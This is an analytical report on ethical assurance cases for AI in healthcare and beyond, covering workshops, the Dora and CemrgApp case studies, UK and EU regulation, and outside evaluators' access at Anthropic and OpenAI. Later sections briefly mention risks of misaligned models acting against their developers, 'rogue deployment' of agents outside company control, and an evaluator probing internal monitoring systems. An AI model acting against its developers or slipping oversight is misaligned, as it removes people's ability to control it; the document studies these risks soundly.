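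The fairness case for the diabetes tool is closer to practice. Kaas and colleagues wrote about a real research model trained on patient records from Bradford, and two of the nine authors had helped to build it. A clinician had advised the developers several times on which measurements to use. But Kaas and colleagues set out questions and possible claims rather than a finished case, and they report no change to the model. The tool was still in development, so they had no evidence from clinics.

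### Workshops on mental health, healthcare and digital twins

The Alan Turing Institute held a series of events in 2022 about digital mental health technologies, such as wellness apps and headbands that record brain activity. Its researchers and the participants wrote two argument patterns, or reusable templates, one for fairness and one for explainability. The fairness pattern has four parts: bias mitigation, non-exclusion, non-discrimination and equitable impact. The institute's *Applying argument-based assurance to AI-based digital mental health technologies* doesn't give the number of participants or name any product for which a team completed an assurance case. The patterns may save later teams some work, but they aren't evidence that any app became fairer.

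*Trustworthy and Ethical Assurance of Digital Health and Healthcare* (Burr, Arana and colleagues, 2024) describes a second project, which ran from April to December 2023 and held workshops with three groups. The first group was regulators and policymakers, including people from the Care Quality Commission, NHS England and the Information Commissioner's Office. The second was practitioners, who sketched part of a case for a hypothetical healthcare system. The third was researchers, who suggested claims and evidence for the diabetes tool. The report gives no attendance figures. Three members of the project team analysed the discussions, first separately and then together.

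The regulators liked the idea that developers would have to explain and justify how they had made a system fair, but noted that a developer has limited control over whether a hospital uses it fairly. Practitioners said that companies usually start to think about ethics after someone identifies a specific risk, or after harm has occurred and people worry about the company's reputation. Starting this late is a problem for a method that relies on early reflection. Security and data privacy got more resources because the law required them.

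Several researchers had trouble writing claims about fairness and tended to write about good management instead, such as having an accountable project lead. An assurance case full of these claims could look thorough without addressing whether the system treats anyone unfairly. The developers of the TEA platform, a piece of software, revised or added features partly in response to the workshops. Burr and colleagues don't report that the workshops changed any AI system.

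The third project, in 2024, concerned digital twins, which are computer models of particular real things, such as one patient's heart, updated with data from the real thing. Its organisers wanted to put into practice the Gemini Principles, British guidelines for digital twins that cover matters such as public good, security and quality. The project included case studies from the British Antarctic Survey and a research network on cardiovascular digital twins, according to the Digital Twin Hub's *Trustworthy and ethical assurance of digital twins*. Burr, Anderson and colleagues' *Trustworthy and Ethical Assurance of Digital Twins* summarises the results as jointly designed assurance cases and a set of priorities for each field: explainability in healthcare, accuracy in environmental modelling and safety in infrastructure. The summary mentions no changes to design or deployment decisions.

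The project also surveyed people who work with digital twins. In the Alan Turing Institute's *Analysis of Survey Results*, 48% of respondents said a tool for building structured arguments would increase trust in their digital twins. Another 38% were interested but wanted more information, and 14% saw no value in it. The analysis gives percentages but not the number of respondents. The respondents were already interested in the subject, and they were only predicting that others would trust their work more.

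The answers about current practice are more useful. Most respondents were satisfied with how they communicated their assurance work, yet 64% did so by talking in meetings, and 42% had no structured approach to communicating it. Of the respondents' organisations, 72% had no established definition or framework for a trustworthy and ethical digital twin. Structured cases would therefore give many teams something they lack, whether or not they feel a need for it.

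### Dora, a telephone assistant for patients

The most informative application so far is to Dora, an automated assistant that phones patients, discusses their symptoms and identifies those who need to speak to a clinician. *Ethics in conversation* (Kaas, Porter and colleagues, 2023) describes it as in routine use in the NHS, with 12 hospital trusts as customers. Its best-tested use is checking on patients after cataract surgery. The six authors, three from the University of York and three from Dora's developer, Ufonia, applied PRAISE to it over four workshops, with early help from two other people.

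They started with better evidence than most projects have. In one study, Dora flagged 94% of the patients an eye specialist would have flagged and cleared 86% of those the specialist would have cleared. A review of 1,015 calls found that 742 patients answered and completed the call, and 445 of these no longer needed an appointment. That is 60% of the completed calls but only 44% of all calls. For a claim about justice, one would want to know whether the patients in the other 273 calls were more often deaf, confused or uncomfortable speaking English.

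The workshops drew attention to clinicians, whom the existing safety work had considered less carefully. If Dora handles the easy calls, doctors and nurses might have more time for skilled work. Or they might see only difficult cases and burn out sooner, while trainees lose the routine conversations they learn from. Individual clinicians generally have no say in whether their hospital uses Dora, and once it has a list of patients it may ring 80 of them at the same time, so nobody can step into every call. A clinician could still be blamed for a mistake. Kaas and colleagues use the term "moral crumple zone" for people who may have to answer for a machine they barely control.

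Patients who can't use Dora because they speak no English or have cognitive impairments miss out on its convenience. But they might still gain from the time clinicians saved on everyone else, since the average wait for a follow-up in one cataract service fell from six weeks towards a target of three or four. A team that listed only who could use the system would have missed this possible benefit.

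The participants suggested letting patients choose a human caller, giving them a number to ring with concerns, clarifying who is responsible for mistakes, and making sure clinicians get opportunities for training. Kaas and colleagues don't report that Ufonia or any hospital adopted these suggestions. The exercise had some value because it changed what the participants thought they should investigate, but there is no evidence yet that it changed how Dora works or how hospitals use it.

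The case also could not yet support the claim that using Dora is ethically acceptable. The participants found no clearly unacceptable combination of roles, but they assumed that Dora's limits on people's autonomy were not "undue", and whether the limits on clinicians were undue remained an open question. Patient representatives, frontline clinicians, hospital managers and regulators were to join later workshops. Half the authors worked for the developer. To their credit, they published many doubts about their own product, but they were not best placed to judge whether the remaining burdens were fair.

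### A heart-scan tool with half its evidence missing

Burr and colleagues also describe a partial fairness case for a tool in CemrgApp, a software package for analysing images of the heart. The tool finds scar tissue in the heart's left upper chamber on MRI scans. Such scarring plays a part in abnormal heart rhythms. Members of the CemrgApp project, who had not used argument-based assurance before, drafted the case with the researchers. The participants decided that assuring the whole package would be too hard, so they concentrated on this one tool. The report does not give the number of participants.

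Their case has six property claims and three pieces of evidence:

| Claim about the tool | Evidence in the case | What the team still needs |
|---|---|---|
| It reduces unwanted differences between operators | A study of whether repeated analyses agree | New checks when the software changes |
| Its images help patients take part in decisions | None | Surveys or discussions with patients |
| Its interface is intuitive | An operating protocol written with clinicians | Formal tests with a representative group of users |
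| It is open source and easy for clinicians to obtain | Public code and a licence | Evidence that clinicians can install and run it |
| It needs little computing power | None | A suitable measure |
| It does not discriminate between patient groups | None | Accuracy results for each group |

The last claim, which most people would call fairness, has no evidence to support it. The developers had balanced their data by sex, so that 42% came from women, but balanced data don't guarantee equal accuracy. The tool could still do worse on elderly patients or people with several illnesses. The best-supported claim, about consistency, doesn't show that the tool is fair either, since a tool can make the same mistake about the same patient every time.

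The team deserves credit for leaving the gaps visible. The diagram shows a claim with nothing underneath it, a gap that a prose report could easily have passed over after mentioning the balanced data. But the developers don't report changing the tool as a result, and the case concerns an intended future use. Its context note specifies that trained professionals will use the tool to support diagnosis, while the report describes CemrgApp as purely a research tool that no clinic uses for diagnosis. The assurance case's influence on decisions will be tested if somebody wants to put the tool into a clinic while the last row of the table is still empty.

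The project also showed that few CemrgApp users reported problems on GitHub, a website where programmers share code, even though the developers had invited them to. The developers suspect that some users would rather send an email than open an account there. Patients would presumably be even less willing to open one.

### The TEA platform in 2026

The Alan Turing Institute hopes that teams will do this work on the TEA platform. A user signs up, creates a case, and enters the main goal. The software then offers only the elements that can go next and draws the diagram. Under a property claim, for example, the user can add a narrower claim or evidence. Users can also start from a template or import an existing case from a file. Organisations with sensitive information can run the platform on their own computers.

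By January 2026, the TEA Platform also had a training curriculum and a "Discover" section for browsing publicly shared cases and argument patterns. Support for third-party plugins was still listed as "Coming Soon". The Alan Turing Institute has also been building a companion database, *TEA Techniques*, to help teams find ways to produce evidence for their claims. The database could be more valuable than the other additions, because the CemrgApp team could draw its diagram well enough but lacked tests to put in it.

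It is hard to tell how many people use the platform. Its description gives no number of users or published cases. Around autumn 2025, the Alan Turing Institute's *assuranceplatform* code repository had 29 stars (a sort of public bookmark), 8 copies made by other accounts and one formal release. Over the previous year, five people had opened 39 bug reports or feature requests, and developers had submitted 58 sets of changes, so a small group was actively working on the software. These figures don't measure how many hospitals or companies were using it, because most users of the website would never need to visit the repository.

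Assessing whether the platform does any good would require knowing how many shared cases describe real systems, how many have evidence under every claim, and how often a reader's comment led a team to change something. Even a large number of users would only show that people find the platform convenient.

### Does the method improve outcomes?

None of these applications included a comparison with a similar project that didn't use the method. The eight people in the Dora workshops may have uncovered the risks to clinicians because they used PRAISE, or because they spent several sessions discussing the ethics of one product. They might have found the same risks with a good checklist and the same amount of time.

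Engineers have used safety cases for decades, but there is no conclusive evidence for them either. Mark Sujan and Ibrahim Habli, who have written about bringing safety cases into healthcare, say this is because serious accidents are rare and practice varies between industries.

Major accidents are so rare that the effect of safety cases on them is hard to measure, as a rough calculation shows. Suppose an offshore platform without a safety case has a major accident once in 1,000 years on average, and a safety case would halve that rate. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference by the usual statistical standard, researchers would have to observe about 47,000 years of operation with safety cases and the same without. With 100 platforms in each group, that would take about 470 years.

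Data from different industries is hard to pool because safety cases vary between them. A nuclear operator and a railway may both have a document called a safety case, but what it contains, who reviews it and what happens if the reviewer objects may all differ. If the nuclear plants had fewer accidents, the reason might be their inspectors or their engineering rather than their safety cases. Comparing an industry with its own past is no easier, as the offshore industry after Piper Alpha shows.

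The first difficulty is less serious for ethical assurance. If a triage tool misses more patients from poor districts, it does so every week, and a hospital can measure this within months. The second difficulty is probably more serious, because teams may mean quite different things by a fairness case and must also agree on what counts as a good outcome.

Recent research on healthcare digital twins has found a need for assurance but has not tested whether assurance works. *Realising the digital twin* (2026) reports concerns that developers have too little empirical evidence for the value of digital twins, and recommends systematic assurance as part of the answer. That is sensible, but assurance also needs evidence of its value.

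### Small teams and the cost of a case

The Alan Turing Institute's *Trustworthy and Ethical Assurance Platform* acknowledges that building an assurance case may take significant time and organisational capacity, because it ideally involves many affected people and experts from across the project. It adds that large or scattered teams have particular difficulty. Small organisations have a different problem, because much of the work doesn't shrink with the team. If a case took 300 hours, it would use about 6% of the yearly working time of a company of three, but only 0.2% of that of a company of 100.

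The Institute replies that the method is flexible, so a team can follow a "tiered or proportional" approach, in which the effort should match the risk. A clinic that uses AI to word its appointment reminders might need one page listing who could be harmed and what the clinic did about it. A tool that decides who gets an intensive care bed needs the full argument, a large test and an independent reviewer. CemrgApp's developers kept the work manageable by covering one tool instead of the whole package.

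This is a good answer for low-risk projects, but it has two weaknesses. First, a small company can build a dangerous product. If two people write a triage tool, its patients need as much protection as those of a large manufacturer. If the company can't afford an adequate case, it shouldn't release the tool unless somebody else, such as the hospitals that want to buy it, pays for the case. Outside help may also be hard to buy. *Growing the UK's AI Assurance Market in Defence and Security* (Knack, Shute and Ashurst, 2026) reports that a range of factors limit both the supply of and demand for AI assurance services.

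Second, a team has to judge the risk before it has done the work that might reveal it. Burr and colleagues themselves warn that systems classed as low-risk can get too little attention, and that small risks can become large when organisations combine systems. Suppose the reminder tool also records who fails to reply, and a year later the hospital starts removing those patients from its waiting list. The one-page case on file would now cover a system that can lead to patients losing their treatment. A short case should therefore name the changes that would require a longer one, such as any use of the tool's output to decide who gets care.

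In the survey, people who work with digital twins cited a need for training in the method and for proof of its value, to justify the effort to their organisations, more often than a need for time or money. Time and money may therefore not be the main obstacles, at least for this group. The method's developers can provide training straight away, but not proof.

### A study that could settle the matter

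Comparing teams that already write ethical assurance cases with teams that don't would be misleading, because the teams that volunteer are probably more careful already. For a fair test, researchers would recruit comparable projects before design begins, for example at hospitals that each plan to introduce a tool for predicting which patients will deteriorate. They would then randomly choose which teams build a case. The other teams should get the same money and hours for ordinary testing and ethical discussion. Otherwise, any improvement might be due only to the extra time.

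Before the first team starts, the researchers would publish the outcomes they intend to measure. These might include:

- the difference between patient groups in how often the tool misses deterioration, six months after release
- the number of serious problems that staff or patients discover after release
- the share of patients with a complaint who get a reasoned answer or a correction
- the hours each team spent

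The people measuring these outcomes should not know which teams wrote a case, and a team's confidence in its own tool should not count as an outcome. The researchers also have to decide in advance how to treat cancelled projects. If writing a case leads a team to abandon a bad tool, that may be the method's greatest success, but comparing only released tools would leave it out.

The study would have to be fairly large. If half of ordinary projects release a tool with an unacceptable difference between patient groups, and writing a case cuts this to a quarter, the study would need about 58 projects with a case and 58 without to have an 80% chance of detecting the improvement. If writing a case cut the share only to 40%, it would need nearly 390 of each. One country may not have that many comparable projects, so a first study could detect only a large benefit.

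A quicker experiment, taking weeks instead of years, could adapt the planted-fault test suggested for language models. Researchers would give 60 teams the same project file, containing biased data and a misleading test report. Half the teams would build an assurance case, and the rest would review the project in their usual way. However, finding a fault in an exercise is easier than delaying a real product because of one.

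Teams about to try the method could collect some evidence with little effort. Before the first workshop, each member would write down what the team plans to build, whom it will test the system on and when it expects to release it, and give the answers to someone outside the project. At release, that person would compare the answers with what the team did and ask the reason for each difference. Without a control group, this couldn't rule out that the team would have made some of the changes anyway. But if Ufonia and its hospitals had done this in 2023, readers would at least know whether any patient could choose a human caller.

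## What standing does it have in law and policy?

No UK or EU law requires a team to write an ethical assurance case, and no regulator in either place has promised to accept one as proof that a system is lawful. The UK government has tried to build a market for AI assurance, while the EU has written narrower assessments into law. The largest AI companies publish arguments about their own models, mostly about catastrophic risks.

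### UK policy from 2021 to 2026

In December 2021 the UK's Centre for Data Ethics and Innovation, then a government advisory body, published a roadmap for developing an industry of firms that check AI systems. The roadmap created no legal duties. In 2023 the government set out five principles (safety, transparency, fairness, accountability, and the ability to contest a decision) and left existing regulators to apply them in their own fields.

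The UK government's *Introduction to AI assurance* (2024) defines assurance as measuring, evaluating and communicating the trustworthiness of AI systems. A bias test and an argument both fit this definition. However, the document's sample list of techniques omits assurance cases. The six techniques listed are risk assessment, impact assessment, bias audit, compliance audit, conformity assessment and formal verification, which uses mathematical proof to check that a system meets a specification.

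The guidance puts great weight on technical standards, even claiming that "without standards we have advice, not assurance". That test is hard for ethical assurance to meet. In the government's example of a bias audit, the team has to decide whether some bias is acceptable. A standard can specify how to measure bias, but not how much of it the patients of a particular hospital should accept.

The government also keeps an online collection of assurance techniques, with case studies written by the organisations that used them, including the Alan Turing Institute's account of its mental health workshops. The government states that it does not endorse the techniques or organisations listed, and a listing does not certify any product or assurance case. A supplier that presented a listing as official approval would be misleading its customers.

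By 2025 the government was more worried about the quality of the people doing the checking. The UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) counts more than 524 companies in the UK assurance market, worth about £1.01 billion in 2024, but concedes that the quality of what they sell is unclear. No organisation accredited by UKAS, the national accreditation service, issued any of the existing certificates of competence in AI assurance. The government considered three remedies:

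- **Certifying individuals**, which it preferred for the near term. A consortium would first draft a voluntary code of ethics and a list of the skills an assurer needs.
- **Certifying processes**, such as a method for auditing bias. The government thought the market too immature, and warned that a certificate might imply a consensus that doesn't exist.
- **Accrediting firms**, which it also judged premature.

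The work did not cover certifying AI products. So even if the whole plan succeeds, a hospital will be able to hire a qualified assurer, but no official body will have declared its triage tool fair.

The consortium now has its main members. According to *DSIT's AI Assurance Roadmap Takes its Next Step*, by the trade association techUK, BCS, the professional body for computing, leads on professional certification, while the National Physical Laboratory and the AI Security Institute are central to the work on innovation and measurement. techUK leads an industry advisory group. The government also promised £11 million for new assurance methods, with a first round of applications in spring 2026. UKAS is developing accreditation for bodies that certify companies against ISO/IEC 42001, a standard for managing AI. Such a certificate covers how a company manages its AI work, so a certified company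 can still build a tool that patients have good reason to reject.

### The nearest UK legal duties

English health law already requires a clinical safety case for software like the triage tool. The manufacturer of a health IT system must produce one under the NHS standard DCB0129, and the hospital must produce another for its own use of the system under DCB0160. Both standards concern harm to patients. The team could therefore record a clinical hazard if the tool missed more emergencies among people from the poorer district, but would have no obvious place to record that nobody had asked those patients which measure of fairness they preferred.

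Other duties cover part of that gap. Under the Equality Act 2010, a public hospital must have due regard to equality when it makes decisions, and data protection law requires an impact assessment for high-risk uses of personal data. An ethical assurance case could provide useful evidence for meeting both duties. The data protection regulator, the ICO, offers its example fairness case as a way to organise evidence, but a team that follows it must still meet each legal duty separately.

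### What the EU AI Act asks for

The EU AI Act, which became law in 2024, regulates AI according to its use. Its list of high-risk uses includes triaging emergency patients, sorting job applicants and assessing creditworthiness. Two of the assessments it requires for high-risk systems overlap with an ethical assurance case. The provider, usually the developer, carries out a conformity assessment before selling the system. Some deployers, including public bodies such as state hospitals, must assess the system's impact on fundamental rights before first using it.

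| | Conformity assessment | Fundamental rights impact assessment | Ethical assurance case |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who writes it | The provider | The deployer | The project team, with affected people |
| What it has to show | The system meets the Act's requirements on risk, data, records, human oversight and accuracy | Whom the system may harm and how, who will oversee it, and what happens if things go wrong | Why the evidence supports a stated ethical claim |
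| Duty to consult affected people | None | None, though the Act's preamble encourages it | Central to the method |
| Who checks it | For most listed uses, the provider itself | An authority receives the results but need not approve them | Whoever the team lets in |

The conformity assessment involves more argument than its name suggests. In the technical file, the provider must give reasons for its main design choices, describe any trade-offs it made to meet the requirements, and explain why its performance measures suit the system. The triage team would therefore have to defend its choice to equalise missed emergencies, much as it would in a warrant. But the public would not normally see that defence, because the file is for the authorities.

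Neither assessment requires anyone to show that the system does good, or that its benefits go to the people who bear its risks. Under the Act, the provider must judge the remaining risk "acceptable" but, unlike under PRAISE, need not draw up a table of who gains and who loses. For example, a robo-taxi company could complete all its EU paperwork without mentioning the taxi drivers who lose their jobs.

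Most of this does not apply yet. The high-risk duties were due to apply from 2 August 2026. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed a delay, partly because the technical standards weren't ready, and in 2026 the European Parliament and the member states agreed on new dates. Under those dates, the duties apply to the listed uses, including emergency triage, from 2 December 2027, and to AI built into products that already need safety approval, such as lifts and toys, from 2 August 2028.

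Some duties already apply. Bans on certain practices, such as scoring people on their social behaviour in ways that lead to unjustified treatment, took effect in February 2025. Duties for developers of general-purpose models followed in August 2025, and the Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. Developers of the most powerful models can follow a voluntary code of practice to show that they comply. Under the code, they must send the Commission a report explaining why the model's risks are acceptable and under what conditions that justification would no longer hold.

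This is the nearest thing in EU law to an assurance case, and under the second requirement signatories in effect have to identify defeaters in advance. But the four risks that every signatory has to assess (chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons; loss of control over the model; cyberattacks; and large-scale manipulation) don't include unfairness to a particular group of patients.

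### What AI companies argue about their own models

The companies' published arguments are similarly narrow. METR, a nonprofit evaluator, describes the main AI developers' safety policies as commitments to evaluate and mitigate "severe risks". Since 2025, OpenAI's framework for deciding when a model needs stronger safeguards has covered biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks, and AI that improves itself. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, in which Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI participated, examines the risk of a "rogue deployment", in which AI agents inside a company operate outside its control.

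Anthropic's Risk Report of August 2026 is one of the most developed examples. METR reviewed its sections on automated AI research and on the risk that a misaligned model might act against its developer's intentions in high-stakes settings. These sections concern autonomy in one sense, because people who lost control of a powerful model would also lose control of much else. They have little bearing on whether a patient can refuse to have a model summarise her medical notes.

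Anthropic and OpenAI have also published results from bias tests. Like a model card on its own, these results don't show why a score is good enough for use in a clinic or a job centre, or whom the model benefits and harms.

Arguing about catastrophes first makes sense because they may be irreversible and the developer is often the only party able to prevent them. A developer also can't know every hospital that will use its model, so it can't argue that each use is fair. It could still give hospitals more evidence, for example by publishing error rates for different languages and dialects. Without that evidence, a hospital has to run all the tests itself or take the supplier's word.

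### Outside evaluators at Anthropic and OpenAI

In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, promised to give outside evaluators "employee-like access", and compared the plan to having supervisors work inside large banks. OpenAI's Sam Altman made a similar promise. Reuters then reported that both companies had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish because they feared for their trade secrets (Stan, 2026, *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says*).

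The terms matter because they determine what an outsider can find and what everybody else will learn of it. Six METR employees now work at Anthropic, as EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports. The company's conditions appear in a Ukrainian news article, Сизов (2026), in *Anthropic дозволяє незалежним дослідникам зазирнути «під капот» з доступом на рівні співробітників*. At OpenAI, each of four organisations has its own agreement. Transluce has published the terms of its six-week pilot in detail:

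| | METR at Anthropic | Transluce at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| Access | Company laptops, offices and internal tools, roughly as Anthropic's own risk teams have | A handful of models, selected tests, past transcripts and safety case documents |
| Further information | Anthropic encourages staff to share it as they would with colleagues | OpenAI decides on each request |
| Veto | None | None over the report, but Transluce can't publish results about internal-only models |
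| Redaction | Narrow categories set in advance, such as customer data and model architecture | OpenAI may request it for intellectual property and other non-public information |
| What the evaluator may disclose | Whether it thinks a redaction was justified | Which requests OpenAI refused, and whether restrictions affected the conclusions |

Transluce writes that its access is not comparable to an employee's. Critics quoted in MPR News' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) make the same complaint about the whole programme. Apollo Research, another of the four, has to involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation with an OpenAI employee who contacts it and isn't on an approved list. Sydney Von Arx, who founded the research group Nightingale, pointed out that no assessor can read the company's internal messages, and that employees are the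 people who tell an outsider what she is missing. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to other employees and that it expects to deepen the relationships. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the pilot because nobody forced OpenAI to run it, but thinks it falls short of Altman's pledge.

The rule about internal-only models is probably the most serious restriction. Apollo Research argues that some of the gravest dangers may arise while a company uses a model internally, long before release. Transluce will have access to at least one such model, but the public won't see what it finds. The full findings will go to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. That is better than leaving them with the team that built the model, but a committee of the developer's own board can't reassure anyone who distrusts the developer.

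### Vetoes and redactions in practice

A veto could do the most damage in principle, but other limits did more in these reviews. *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026) assessed that section for METR under older terms, which let Anthropic block publication or remove any part of the text. Anthropic removed nothing, but the review was fairly light and relied only on the company's internal report.

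Two weeks later METR published a much deeper study of how far AI was speeding up Anthropic's research, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR writes that it could share its main conclusions about risk freely, but that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, saying it could help rival developers. METR also writes that Anthropic had the right to redact any non-public information in the study, not just the narrow categories the company had announced in October.

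The two reviews suggest that, in any assurance case built on confidential evidence, the closer evaluators get to the important facts, the less of what they learn they can share. The lighter review let readers follow nearly all of the reasoning, but its reviewers had seen less. Readers of the deeper review have to rely on METR's judgement of redacted evidence, much of which, METR says, had several plausible interpretations.

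METR handled this well by publishing a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss. A hospital that can't release patient records could similarly at least mark each claim in its assurance case that depends on them, so readers know which claims they are taking on trust.

Liam Byrne, chair of the House of Commons business committee, asked Anthropic for the unredacted study, and the company declined. In his reply of 4 December 2026, *METR's Report on Artificial Intelligence Research and Development at Anthropic* (Byrne, 2026), he accepts that there is a case for not publishing trade secrets, and asks for a confidential copy by 11 December. His argument is strong because Anthropic objected to public disclosure, which a confidential copy would avoid. The exchange also shows how weak a voluntary system is, since elected representatives who wanted to check a claim of great public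 importance had to ask the company a second time.

Gyges (2026) argues in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that it is not. METR admits that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and it shares a research centre with some of them. Gyges thinks an accountant with such ties would have to step aside from an audit. He adds that METR is too small for the job and that Anthropic can withdraw any authority METR has. A bank can't dismiss its supervisor, so the comparison with banking is misleading on that last point.

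METR has nevertheless disagreed with Anthropic in public. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR accepts that catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low but thinks the models had plausibly already crossed the company's early warning threshold. METR also reports that, before the new arrangement, one of its staff spent three weeks attacking some of Anthropic's internal monitoring and security systems and found several new vulnerabilities. An evaluator can therefore be useful without the power to compel a company to act, but it needs that power when the company dislikes a finding and does nothing.

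These arrangements also leave out most of what ethical assurance is supposed to cover. Transluce's pilot is about tests for behaviour such as deception, and the METR studies concern loss of control and the pace of AI research. None of this work gives a patient, a job applicant or a taxi driver a way to object.

### Should the law require ethical assurance cases?

The best argument for requiring assurance cases by law is that a careful company may write one voluntarily, but a careless one has every reason not to. British law forbids operating an offshore platform until a regulator has accepted its safety case. If the law treated a hospital's triage tool the same way, Munn's complaint that AI ethics is toothless would lose most of its force. A regulator could also demand the test reports, which a patients' group can't do.

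A legal requirement could also make assurance cases easier to compare. Suppose one supplier reports that its tool misses the same share of patients in two districts, and a rival reports that its warnings are equally reliable in both. A hospital can't tell from these reports which tool is fairer. If the law required each supplier to report, for every group, how many patients its tool flagged correctly, flagged wrongly, missed and correctly left alone, the hospital could calculate all the common group fairness measures for both tools. It would still need to check that the suppliers had tested similar patients.

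The main argument against making assurance compulsory is that people who are required to produce a document will focus on producing it rather than on the analysis it should record. The Nimrod team did this, and language models now make such documents much easier to write. A company that needs a regulator's acceptance will study what the regulator accepted last time and write that. Companies may also become less candid, since an honest list of unresolved doubts could delay a product by months.

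Making assurance cases compulsory would also require people to review them. If 500 systems a year needed a case and a proper review took 100 hours, the work would take 50,000 hours, or about 31 people working full time. A government could afford that many, but each reviewer would need to understand machine learning, the law and the setting where people use the system. The UK government reports that assurance firms already struggle to find people with the full range of skills. It also notes that security certification under one international scheme takes six months to a year on average, and that many firms have opted out because of the cost. A regulator with too few reviewers would either delay useful tools or accept cases it hadn't properly read. Accepting those cases would be worse, because a hospital would then believe that somebody had checked the tool.

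An ethics regulator, unlike an offshore safety regulator, couldn't take the standard of success for granted. To accept a PRAISE case, it would have to judge whether the people affected could reasonably reject the whole project. Few people would want an unelected official to decide whether a disabled passenger's freedom to travel matters more than a driver's career, and companies would reasonably want to know in advance how the official would decide.

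These objections count against requiring proof that a system is ethically acceptable overall, but much less against requiring particular claims. A law could oblige the makers of high-stakes systems to report results for each group, justify their choice of fairness measure, list unresolved doubts, and give people a way to contest decisions. The regulator could check most of that without settling broader moral questions. Penalties for concealing results would be more effective than penalties for a poorly organized argument, and the regulator should examine the system itself as well as the paperwork. Low-risk tools could be exempt until someone uses them for a more serious purpose.

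Public bodies could begin requiring ethical assurance without new legislation, because they buy many of these systems. techUK observes that most organisations buy their AI instead of building it, and that procurement teams are beginning to treat AI governance as a contractual obligation. An NHS hospital could make a fairness case, with supporting evidence, a condition of its next contract for a triage tool. If only one hospital did this, the supplier might sell to somebody else, but it would find it much harder to refuse a condition that every NHS hospital had adopted.
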